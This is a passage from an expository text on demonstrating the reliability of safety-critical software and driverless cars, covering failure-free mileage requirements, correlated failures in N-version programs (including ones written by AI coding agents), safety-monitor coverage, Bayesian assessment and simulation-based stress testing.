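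A developer can fix a bug only after finding it, and the rarest bugs take the longest to appear. According to the model, the 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers would wait some 340,000 years for it. For five other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the curve keeps its shape for eleven powers of ten beyond the measured range. A fix that introduced a new bug would break the pattern.

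After a failure and a fix, a developer can restart the count of failure-free miles, or keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative. Suppose a car causes a death after 50 million miles. A developer who restarts needs another 275 million failure-free miles, while one who keeps the record needs 435 million miles in total, or another 385 million. With the simple formula used here, though, restarting is stricter if the death comes after more than 160 million miles.

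### Programs that fail together

The paired channels in a factory robot reach a low failure rate by combining two parts that are each less reliable. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

If the versions fail independently, combining them makes failures much rarer. In Butler and Finelli's example, each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, so two of them are wrong together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, and testers can measure each version's failure rate in a few weeks. Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

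Hardware channels can fail independently if they have separate power supplies and shielding, but programmers who read the same specification find the same parts hard. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-interception program, and ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

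In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed a screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. The specification in effect required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs.

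Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. If three programs each failed on that many inputs independently, a majority would be wrong about once in two million tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on more varied tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. Using different models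 helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

Better programmers, human or artificial, would not remove the problem, because the rarer failures are, the harder it is to test whether they are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in several billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

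Passing every test in Ron and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence of reliability by aviation standards. Of the 48 programs, 27 had no failures in a million tests. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a claim of at most three failures per million inputs. At that rate, a controller that receives ten inputs a second could fail about every nine hours.

### What testing adds to belief

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asking how much a test should change what an assessor already believes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) recalls their finding that, for commercial aircraft with a target accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to what an assessor already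 believed.

Suppose an assessor thinks a new aircraft's accident rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ per hour, as the manufacturer claims, or 10⁻⁶, a thousand times worse. Test pilots then fly it for 2,000 hours without an accident. This result is almost certain at the lower rate, but it also has a 99.8% chance of occurring at the higher one, so the assessor's confidence in the manufacturer's claim should rise only from 50% to 50.05%. Raising it to 95% would take about 2.9 million hours without an accident.

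An assessor who is highly confident after a feasible test must therefore have been highly confident before it. That earlier confidence has to come from the design, proofs and experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence could not plausibly support a figure like 10⁻⁹ either. Their argument applies to extreme targets. If a warehouse only needs its robots to break down less than once in a thousand hours, 3,000 hours without a breakdown would be strong evidence, and a manager who was still sceptical could run the robots for longer.

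### The RAND mileages

Human drivers cause deaths often enough that the required tests are slightly less impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a developer's vehicles would need to drive to support each of three claims, based on human rates of death, reported injury and reported crashes.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
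|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The requirement in the first row is the 3/*p* rule, and it is a minimum because a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Estimating the death rate requires observing deaths. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an estimate within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

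To show an improvement, the developer has to distinguish two similar rates. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles raises that chance to 80%. For a car that is 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles. So a modest improvement could save many lives every year across a whole country, but no test fleet could drive enough miles to demonstrate it.

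A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to support the first claim about deaths, 400 years for the second and about 500 for the third. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, which makes the requirements too low. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so a test lasting decades would compare the new car with an outdated death rate.

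### Larger fleets and smaller crashes

The RAND study's fleet of 100 cars now looks small. In the mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless taxis cover over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles, but more than 50 years to drive 11 billion.

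Developers can also learn from less serious crashes. The table shows that estimating the rate of reported crashes takes less than a hundredth of the mileage needed to estimate the death rate. A car that rarely hits anything probably kills fewer people, so a low crash rate is useful early evidence. But the ratio of about 174 reported crashes for every death comes from human drivers. A driverless car might avoid nearly all low-speed crashes and still fail to see a pedestrian on a dark, fast road. If it had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but each was five times as likely to kill, the death rate would be the same.

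Replying to Jones, Strigini wrote that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from whether a car already there in large numbers has proved safe enough. He compared this with the US Federal Aviation Administration's position. The agency can look back and see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will also have a low rate or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

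Jones's 100,000 cars can therefore provide evidence only on the later question, and the public bears the risk while the cars collect it. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in the 275 million miles driven to test their safety.

A regulator can limit this risk by letting the fleet grow in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small amount of driving and uses each period without a failure to justify the next. This keeps early losses small if the car is unsafe. Someone must still decide to allow the first cars on the road before there is much of a driving record.

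Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is disappointed that the RAND study cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, although it reaches the same conclusion. He sees nothing dated in the study's questions or calculations. He seems right about the mathematics. Larger fleets have made the first row of the table achievable, but only after release.

### What an update does to the record

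The 3/*p* rule assumes that the car stays the same, that people will use it as the testers did, and that each mile is independent of the others, but none of these assumptions holds in real test programmes.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them at night in the rain. Those 2.75 million miles show only that the death rate in those conditions is below 109 per 100 million miles, or a hundred times the human average. If customers later do 10% of their driving on rainy nights, the overall death rate could be ten times the human average and still be consistent with the test results.

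Miles are not independent when cars with the same software meet the same problem. Ten cars that follow one another through a snowstorm drive ten miles for every mile of road but test the software in much the same situation. If miles always succeeded or failed in groups of ten, a record of 275 million miles would provide only as much evidence as 27.5 million independent miles.

Software updates undermine a failure-free record the most. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate previous experience. If a company drove 4 million miles a week and changed the software weekly, a week without a death would show only that the current version causes fewer than 75 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit nearly 70 times the human rate. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says that a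 company could have driven 300 million miles without a death, yet a change made yesterday could have left its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver.

Strigini accepts that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong but defends it as a check on the best possible case. If a company has too few miles even when all of them count as evidence, it certainly has too few when some do not.

Discarding the whole record after each update would be wasteful, since most changes are small and many are improvements. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of keeping either all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under those conditions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about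 as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. They leave software updates for future work.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a new version of a system. Because the assessor has strong confidence in the original design, they need 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to accept that the old version is at least as safe as a human driver. The distance the new version must then drive depends on the assessor's confidence that the update made nothing worse.

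| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred accounts for 19 million miles of required driving, because only driving the new version can reduce it. At 80% instead of 99%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor's strong confidence applied to the old design. The company has to support the 99% with something other than miles, such as reviews of the change, repeated tests or proofs about the parts it affects.

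Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason a car's record might still count as evidence after many updates. If a simple safety subsystem catches most of the main controller's dangerous errors, and the company doesn't change that subsystem, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant. They call this only a first approximation, because an updated controller makes different errors, and the subsystem may not catch the new ones as often.

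## Combining a simple safety channel with a record of operation

If a simple safety monitor catches most of a car's dangerous errors, its developer may hope to skip most of the driving. The developer would measure how often the main controller gets the car into a hazardous situation, measure the monitor's coverage separately, and multiply:

*accident rate* = *rate of hazards from the main controller* × (1 − *coverage*)

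Coverage is the share of those hazards that the monitor catches and resolves. Suppose the controller creates one hazard in 10,000 miles and the monitor resolves 99.9% of them. The car then crashes once in 10 million miles. Under the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating that crash rate by driving the whole system takes 30 million miles without a crash. Testing the parts separately takes only 30,000 miles without a hazard and 3,000 staged hazards that the monitor resolves without exception. After updating the controller, the developer would repeat only the 30,000 miles.

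This shortcut fails when the controller changes, because the monitor's coverage also depends on the controller. Some hazards are harder to resolve, and the controller determines how many of each kind arise. In the invented example below, the monitor resolves 99% of easy hazards, such as a parked car straight ahead, and 20% of hard ones, such as a cyclist who appears from behind a van.

| Per million miles | Before further training | After further training |
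|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Hard hazards | 10 | 12 |
| Coverage | 91% | 56% |
| Crashes | 8.9 | 9.7 |

The controller now creates 78% fewer hazards, but the car crashes slightly more often. A developer who still used the old coverage figure would have predicted two crashes.

### Replaying simulated crashes with the monitor switched on

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. Their main controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to control, and they saved it at five stages of its training. The safety monitor used no machine learning. It tracked objects with a lidar (a laser scanner) and braked if something ahead came within the car's braking distance.

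Each of the five controllers drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, at four levels of traffic. The researchers recorded each controller's actions and replayed the same trips with the monitor running. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard they wanted to test. They calculated coverage by dividing the number of crashes the monitor prevented by the number the controller had caused without it.

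The table compares the second and fifth controllers.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

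At every level of traffic, the better-trained controller crashed less than the earlier one without the monitor, but more with it. With twice the vehicles, it caused 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. The earlier controller's mistakes happened to be ones the monitor could handle. Terrosi and colleagues calculate that a developer who measured coverage with the second controller and applied it to the fifth would underestimate the crash rate by 39%.

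The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be chance, but the fall in coverage is large and appears in all four rows. Training did help overall, since the monitored car crashed less with the fifth controller than with the first. All five controllers came from one neural network, so the experiment can't show how often improvements backfire. Even at its best, the simulated car crashed about once every 8 kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues offer the numbers only as proof that the effect can occur, which is enough to rule out a safety argument that assumes it can't.

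The experiment also overstated the monitor's benefit, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, and the simulator ran ten steps a second. A real car that braked hard that often would probably be hit from behind.

A human safety driver in a test car also acts as a monitor. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become less alert and more trusting as the car improves, so drivers may get worse at catching the remaining errors. The developer has to reassess the whole car after each change to the controller, whether the monitor is a person or a program.

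### A channel that either has a fault or does not

If a monitor never failed, no change to the controller could reduce its coverage. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, base their reasoning on the probability that a simple channel never fails. The idea came from one author's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor.

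The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the system's target was a probability of failure on demand of no more than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor could reasonably suppose, but not be certain, that it has no design faults.

Call the software system A and the hard-wired system B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault that would make it fail on at least one possible demand. On a demand, the reactor fails to shut down only if both systems fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. The probability that both systems fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

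B's perfection does not change from one demand to the next. If an assessor already knows *p*A and *p*B, seeing A fail on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B has a fault. The two events are then independent, and the assessor can multiply:

*P*(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

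Multiplying two failure probabilities is not valid in the same way. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and none of the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the two probabilities gives a joint failure once in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on difficult demands, both fail on 1% of those demands. That is once in 10,000 demands overall, a hundred times the rate given by multiplication. An assessor would need to know how far the demands that are difficult for one channel are also difficult for the other, and usually cannot measure this.

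The bound of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. The system has a 99% chance of never failing (hardware faults aside) and a 1% chance of failing as often as once in 1,000 demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this with two urns. One holds every demand the reactor might make, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds every version of B that the same kind of team might have built with the same methods, with a black ball for each faulty version. The developer draws from the second urn only once, when building B.

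This makes *p*B difficult to estimate, because nobody can build the channel a hundred times and count the faulty ones. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a formally verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A proof does not rule out faults, because its requirements and assumptions may be wrong. Most of *p*B probably comes from these errors, since the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified software all lay outside the proved parts. A single failure in final testing would show that the channel is imperfect, and the developer would have to replace all of it.

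Tests without failures can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely. The 2017 study therefore relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection". If a reactor makes two demands a year for 50 years, a channel that fails at most once in 10,000 demands has at least a 99% chance of handling all 100, so it is practically perfect for that reactor. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than perfection but gives a weaker bound. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound on the system's failure probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the assessor would want a much stricter definition of quasi-perfect.

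### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice, an assessor doesn't know *p*A and *p*B, and doubts about one may raise doubts about the other. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the reactor, which would make a fault in B more likely too.

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the job well or badly. If they understood it well, *p*A is 0.0001 and *p*B is 0.001. If they understood it badly, the values are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the two products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the product of the averages.

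Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by gathering all shared doubts into one number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault would make the system fail on every demand, so the bound becomes:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

British assessors commonly reject claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because shared faults limit it, as they do for the paired processors in a factory robot.

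An assessor can also avoid estimating *C* by using a later result that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is too can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This figure is much lower than 10⁻⁵, but it leaves a 15% chance that the system is worse, with no limit on how much worse.

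### Monitors that raise false alarms

A reactor's shutdown systems are needed only rarely, whereas the main controller of a car or aircraft works continuously. For cars and aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of dangerous failures by multiplying the controller's failure rate by the probability that its monitor is imperfect, then adding the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. If the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour plus the rate of shared failures.

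Retraining the controller doesn't affect whether the monitor is perfect, so this method avoids the problem with coverage. But it doesn't help with the lidar monitor in the replay experiment, which was certainly imperfect because it missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best. The bound suits monitors with simple, exactly defined jobs, rather than monitors that must detect every hazard on a public road.

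A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. A missed danger requires the controller to fail too, but the monitor can raise a false alarm on its own. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think a 10⁻³ chance of imperfection is enough to guard against missed dangers, but that false alarms with serious consequences may require 10⁻⁶. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, the requirement can be relaxed to about 10⁻³.

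American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the danger. In 1997 the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and had reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers required, so proving that its code met those requirements would not have prevented the failure.

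Suppressing false alarms has its own risks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two main fuel computers had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, but the system still treated it as healthy. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers set it up this way to avoid false alarms. They suggest that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

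### The worst starting belief that the evidence allows

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine trust in the safety channel with the car's driving record. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and no assessor has evidence that detailed. If the assessor fills the gaps by choosing a convenient curve, the assumptions built into it can determine the conclusion when the record contains no accidents.

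In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because the car backs up its learned part with conventional software that engineers can verify. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

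For a record without deaths, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer, the least impressive rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, where a clean record is least able to expose an unsafe car. If *p* is the human death rate per mile and *g* is the goal of *p*/100, then after *n* clean miles the odds that the car meets its goal have risen from 9 to 1 to:

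9 × *e*^((*p* − *g*)*n*) to 1

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car reaches those odds after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/*p* rule. The same formula gives the mileage required for other starting beliefs.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than humans |
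|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row follows because an assessor who is already 95% confident of the stronger claim needs no driving to be 95% confident of the weaker one. A company that wants to reduce its test driving therefore has a strong incentive to argue for a higher starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving this confidence from simulation, verification of the safety subsystems and the history of similar systems. A coverage figure measured with an earlier controller would be a poor basis for it.

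With the 90% starting confidence, one death raises the method's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the simple method. After a death, the worst prior supposes that a car that meets its goal is almost incapable of killing anyone. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest conceivable rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. A death would be so unlikely in such a car that it is strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet its goal. The 10⁻¹⁵ figure made no difference while the record was clean, but it now accounts for most of the required driving.

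### When a longer record makes the assessor less confident

The same kind of calculation produced the mileages needed after a software update, and it also applies to a move to a new city. If the car has driven about 93 million clean miles in the old city, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous needs no clean miles there.

Beyond about 14 billion miles, the requirement starts to rise again. In the worst case, such a long clean record is evidence that the old city was exceptionally safe for the car. This strengthens the assessor's 1% doubt, that the new city is worse than the old one, because that doubt is compatible with an exceptionally safe old city. No company is likely to drive 14 billion miles without a death, but if the assessor is only 80% confident that the new city is no worse, the requirement never falls to zero.

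Something similar happens if the tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, each success raises the assessor's confidence. If the assessor suspects that successes tend to come in runs, confidence rises at first and later falls. After a very long clean record, it seems increasingly likely that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the equipment for checking the results was missing failures.

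If a channel might be perfect, confidence in it does not fall as it passes more tests, but levels off below certainty. In another example, an assessor starts out 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults. If the assessor also sees a 10% chance that successes come in runs, Salako and Zhao's formula limits confidence to about 87%, however many tests the system passes. To exceed 95%, the assessor has to bring that probability below about 4%, for example by varying the tests and checking the results in a different way.

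### Growing the fleet in stages

A new car can't have driven 69 million miles before its first day on the road. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for the staged growth known as confidence bootstrapping.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but test pilots might make only about 1,000 before certification. To certify the type, the regulator only needs enough confidence in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then provide evidence for a larger fleet.

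For example, suppose a regulator is 99% confident that an aircraft's software has no dangerous fault, but doesn't know how often such a fault would cause a failure. The worst fault for the next stage is one that could easily have stayed hidden so far but is likely to appear soon. If the next stage is as long as all previous operation, that fault has an even chance of having stayed hidden and an even chance of then appearing, so the risk of a failure in that stage is at most 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%. If the next stage is ten times as long as all previous operation, the limit rises to about 0.7%. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2023) describes the principle as "assured operation leads observed operation".

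Slow growth means fewer aircraft are flying when a fault first appears, so the airline can ground them before the fault causes more accidents. It doesn't make the fault less likely to exist. The limits of 0.25% and 0.7% depend almost entirely on the initial 99%, which the regulator had to accept before the first passenger flight. If the true figure was 90%, the limits are about ten times higher.

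Salako and Zhao do not expect driverless car software to be free of faults, so a car company has to make a claim about the death rate instead. The early stages of operation provide little evidence about this rate, just as test flights provide little evidence about an aircraft's. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers has about a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without killing anyone.

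### Logs that leave out the kind of error

All these calculations assume that the record is accurate and sufficiently detailed. Salako and Muhammad warn against logs that do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, and calculate how much the missing detail matters. It makes no difference if no errors have occurred, but it can make an enormous difference after a single error.

In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the claim that the record had supported. If the log also records the type of error, the assessor needs about 10 trillion. Less information gives a more favourable result, even though both calculations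 use the worst prior available.

This is because a good monitor might almost never make one type of error. Suppose the log shows a missed danger. In the worst case, a monitor that met its target would make only false alarms, so this one probably doesn't meet it. If the log records only "error", the assessor can't draw that conclusion, because the error could be a false alarm from a good monitor. To reach the figure of 10 trillion, the assessor also needs evidence that even a good monitor makes each type of error at some minimum rate. Without that evidence, worst-case confidence falls to zero after one error and never recovers. This happens because the assessor was willing to rule out so little, and few people would scrap a monitor over it.

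If only a coarse log exists, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the assessor's confidence for every possible combination of false alarms and missed dangers, then using the lowest result. With two errors, there are three combinations to check.

A more detailed log is better, but someone still has to classify each error. The mistake is obvious when a monitor allows a manoeuvre and the car crashes, but if it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. The company has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, much as Terrosi and colleagues did with their recorded trips, and the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the car and the people around it.

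## Simulation, laboratory and track tests

In a simulator, engineers can run the same near miss with and without a safety monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. They can also create situations that a fleet might meet once in a million miles. They can simulate a child running out from behind a bus a thousand times in an afternoon, varying the child's speed or the light slightly each time, to see how the car reacts.

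In simulation, laboratory and track tests, the tester decides what happens. A thousand staged scenes of a child running into the road show how often the car hits the child, but not how often children run out. The results apply to real roads only as far as the simulator, laboratory or track resembles them.

### Testing rare events without waiting for them

In scenario-based testing, engineers put a system through a set of chosen situations. Waymo (2022) does this with a combination of simulation, test tracks and real roads. It ran such tests before it removed the human driver from its cars in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and has since used them to evaluate new software releases. Simulated scenarios are well suited to evaluating releases because engineers can rerun them all after an update.

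Testers can turn such results into a failure rate with a method called importance sampling. They simulate rare events far more often than the events really occur, then weight each run to correct for this. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the formula:

*estimated failure probability* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *f* is 1 if run *x* ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is *p*/*q*, the probability of the run in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

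Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one of every 1,000 approaches to a crossing, and the car hits 2% of these pedestrians. A tester simulates 10,000 approaches and has the pedestrian step out late in half of them.

| | Ordinary approaches | Late pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share in the simulation | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Collisions in 5,000 runs | 0 | 100 |
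| Weighted collisions | 0 | 0.2 |

The weighted total is 0.2 collisions in 10,000 approaches, which equals the correct rate of 2 in 100,000. Random simulation would need about 5 million approaches to produce 100 collisions.

The estimate is fragile, though. If the car had also hit someone in one of the ordinary approaches, that collision would have a weight of 1.998, and the estimate would rise to 22 in 100,000. The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of late pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 200 is late, the true collision rate is five times the estimate.

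Subset simulation is useful when testers don't know in advance which events are dangerous. They run a batch of simulations, keep the riskiest tenth, generate variations on those and repeat. If the tenth they keep in the fifth round are all collisions, the collision probability is about one in 100,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods conducted with input from industry engineers, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but struggle with the number of variables. A scenario with ten variables and ten possible values for each has 10 billion versions, which would take 317 years to simulate at one per second.

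### Searching for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to fix a system needs to know how it fails as well as how often. Stanford AI Lab treats finding the likeliest failure as a separate goal from estimating the overall probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a way of finding it. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method, a learning program chooses disturbances at each time step, and the simulator reports whether the system has failed. The program doesn't need to know how the system works inside. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally:

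maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

Each *s* is a state of the simulation, each *a* is a disturbance, and *E* is the set of failures. The program therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Suppose a car's measurements of a pedestrian's position have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The car hits her if four successive errors add up to 40 centimetres. One error of 40 centimetres and three errors of zero would cause a crash, but four errors of 10 centimetres in the same direction are about 400 times as likely. An engineer who tested only for large single errors would miss this more probable cause.

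The method began in aviation, where *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used it to find the most likely near collisions for a prototype collision-avoidance system. The paper also includes a version that finds situations in which only one of two systems fails, which is useful for checking a software update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) then applied the search to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues found that the search tended to return crashes that no car could have avoided and to repeat the same types of failure. They found more varied and useful failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

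Until recently, researchers had demonstrated such learned searches only on simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found rare failures where random simulation had found none. The study then reduced the failures to a few typical patterns of sensor error, which engineers can reproduce in other driving scenarios. Finding no failures in random simulation is therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious faults. A learned search that finds none provides stronger evidence, though it may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

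### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

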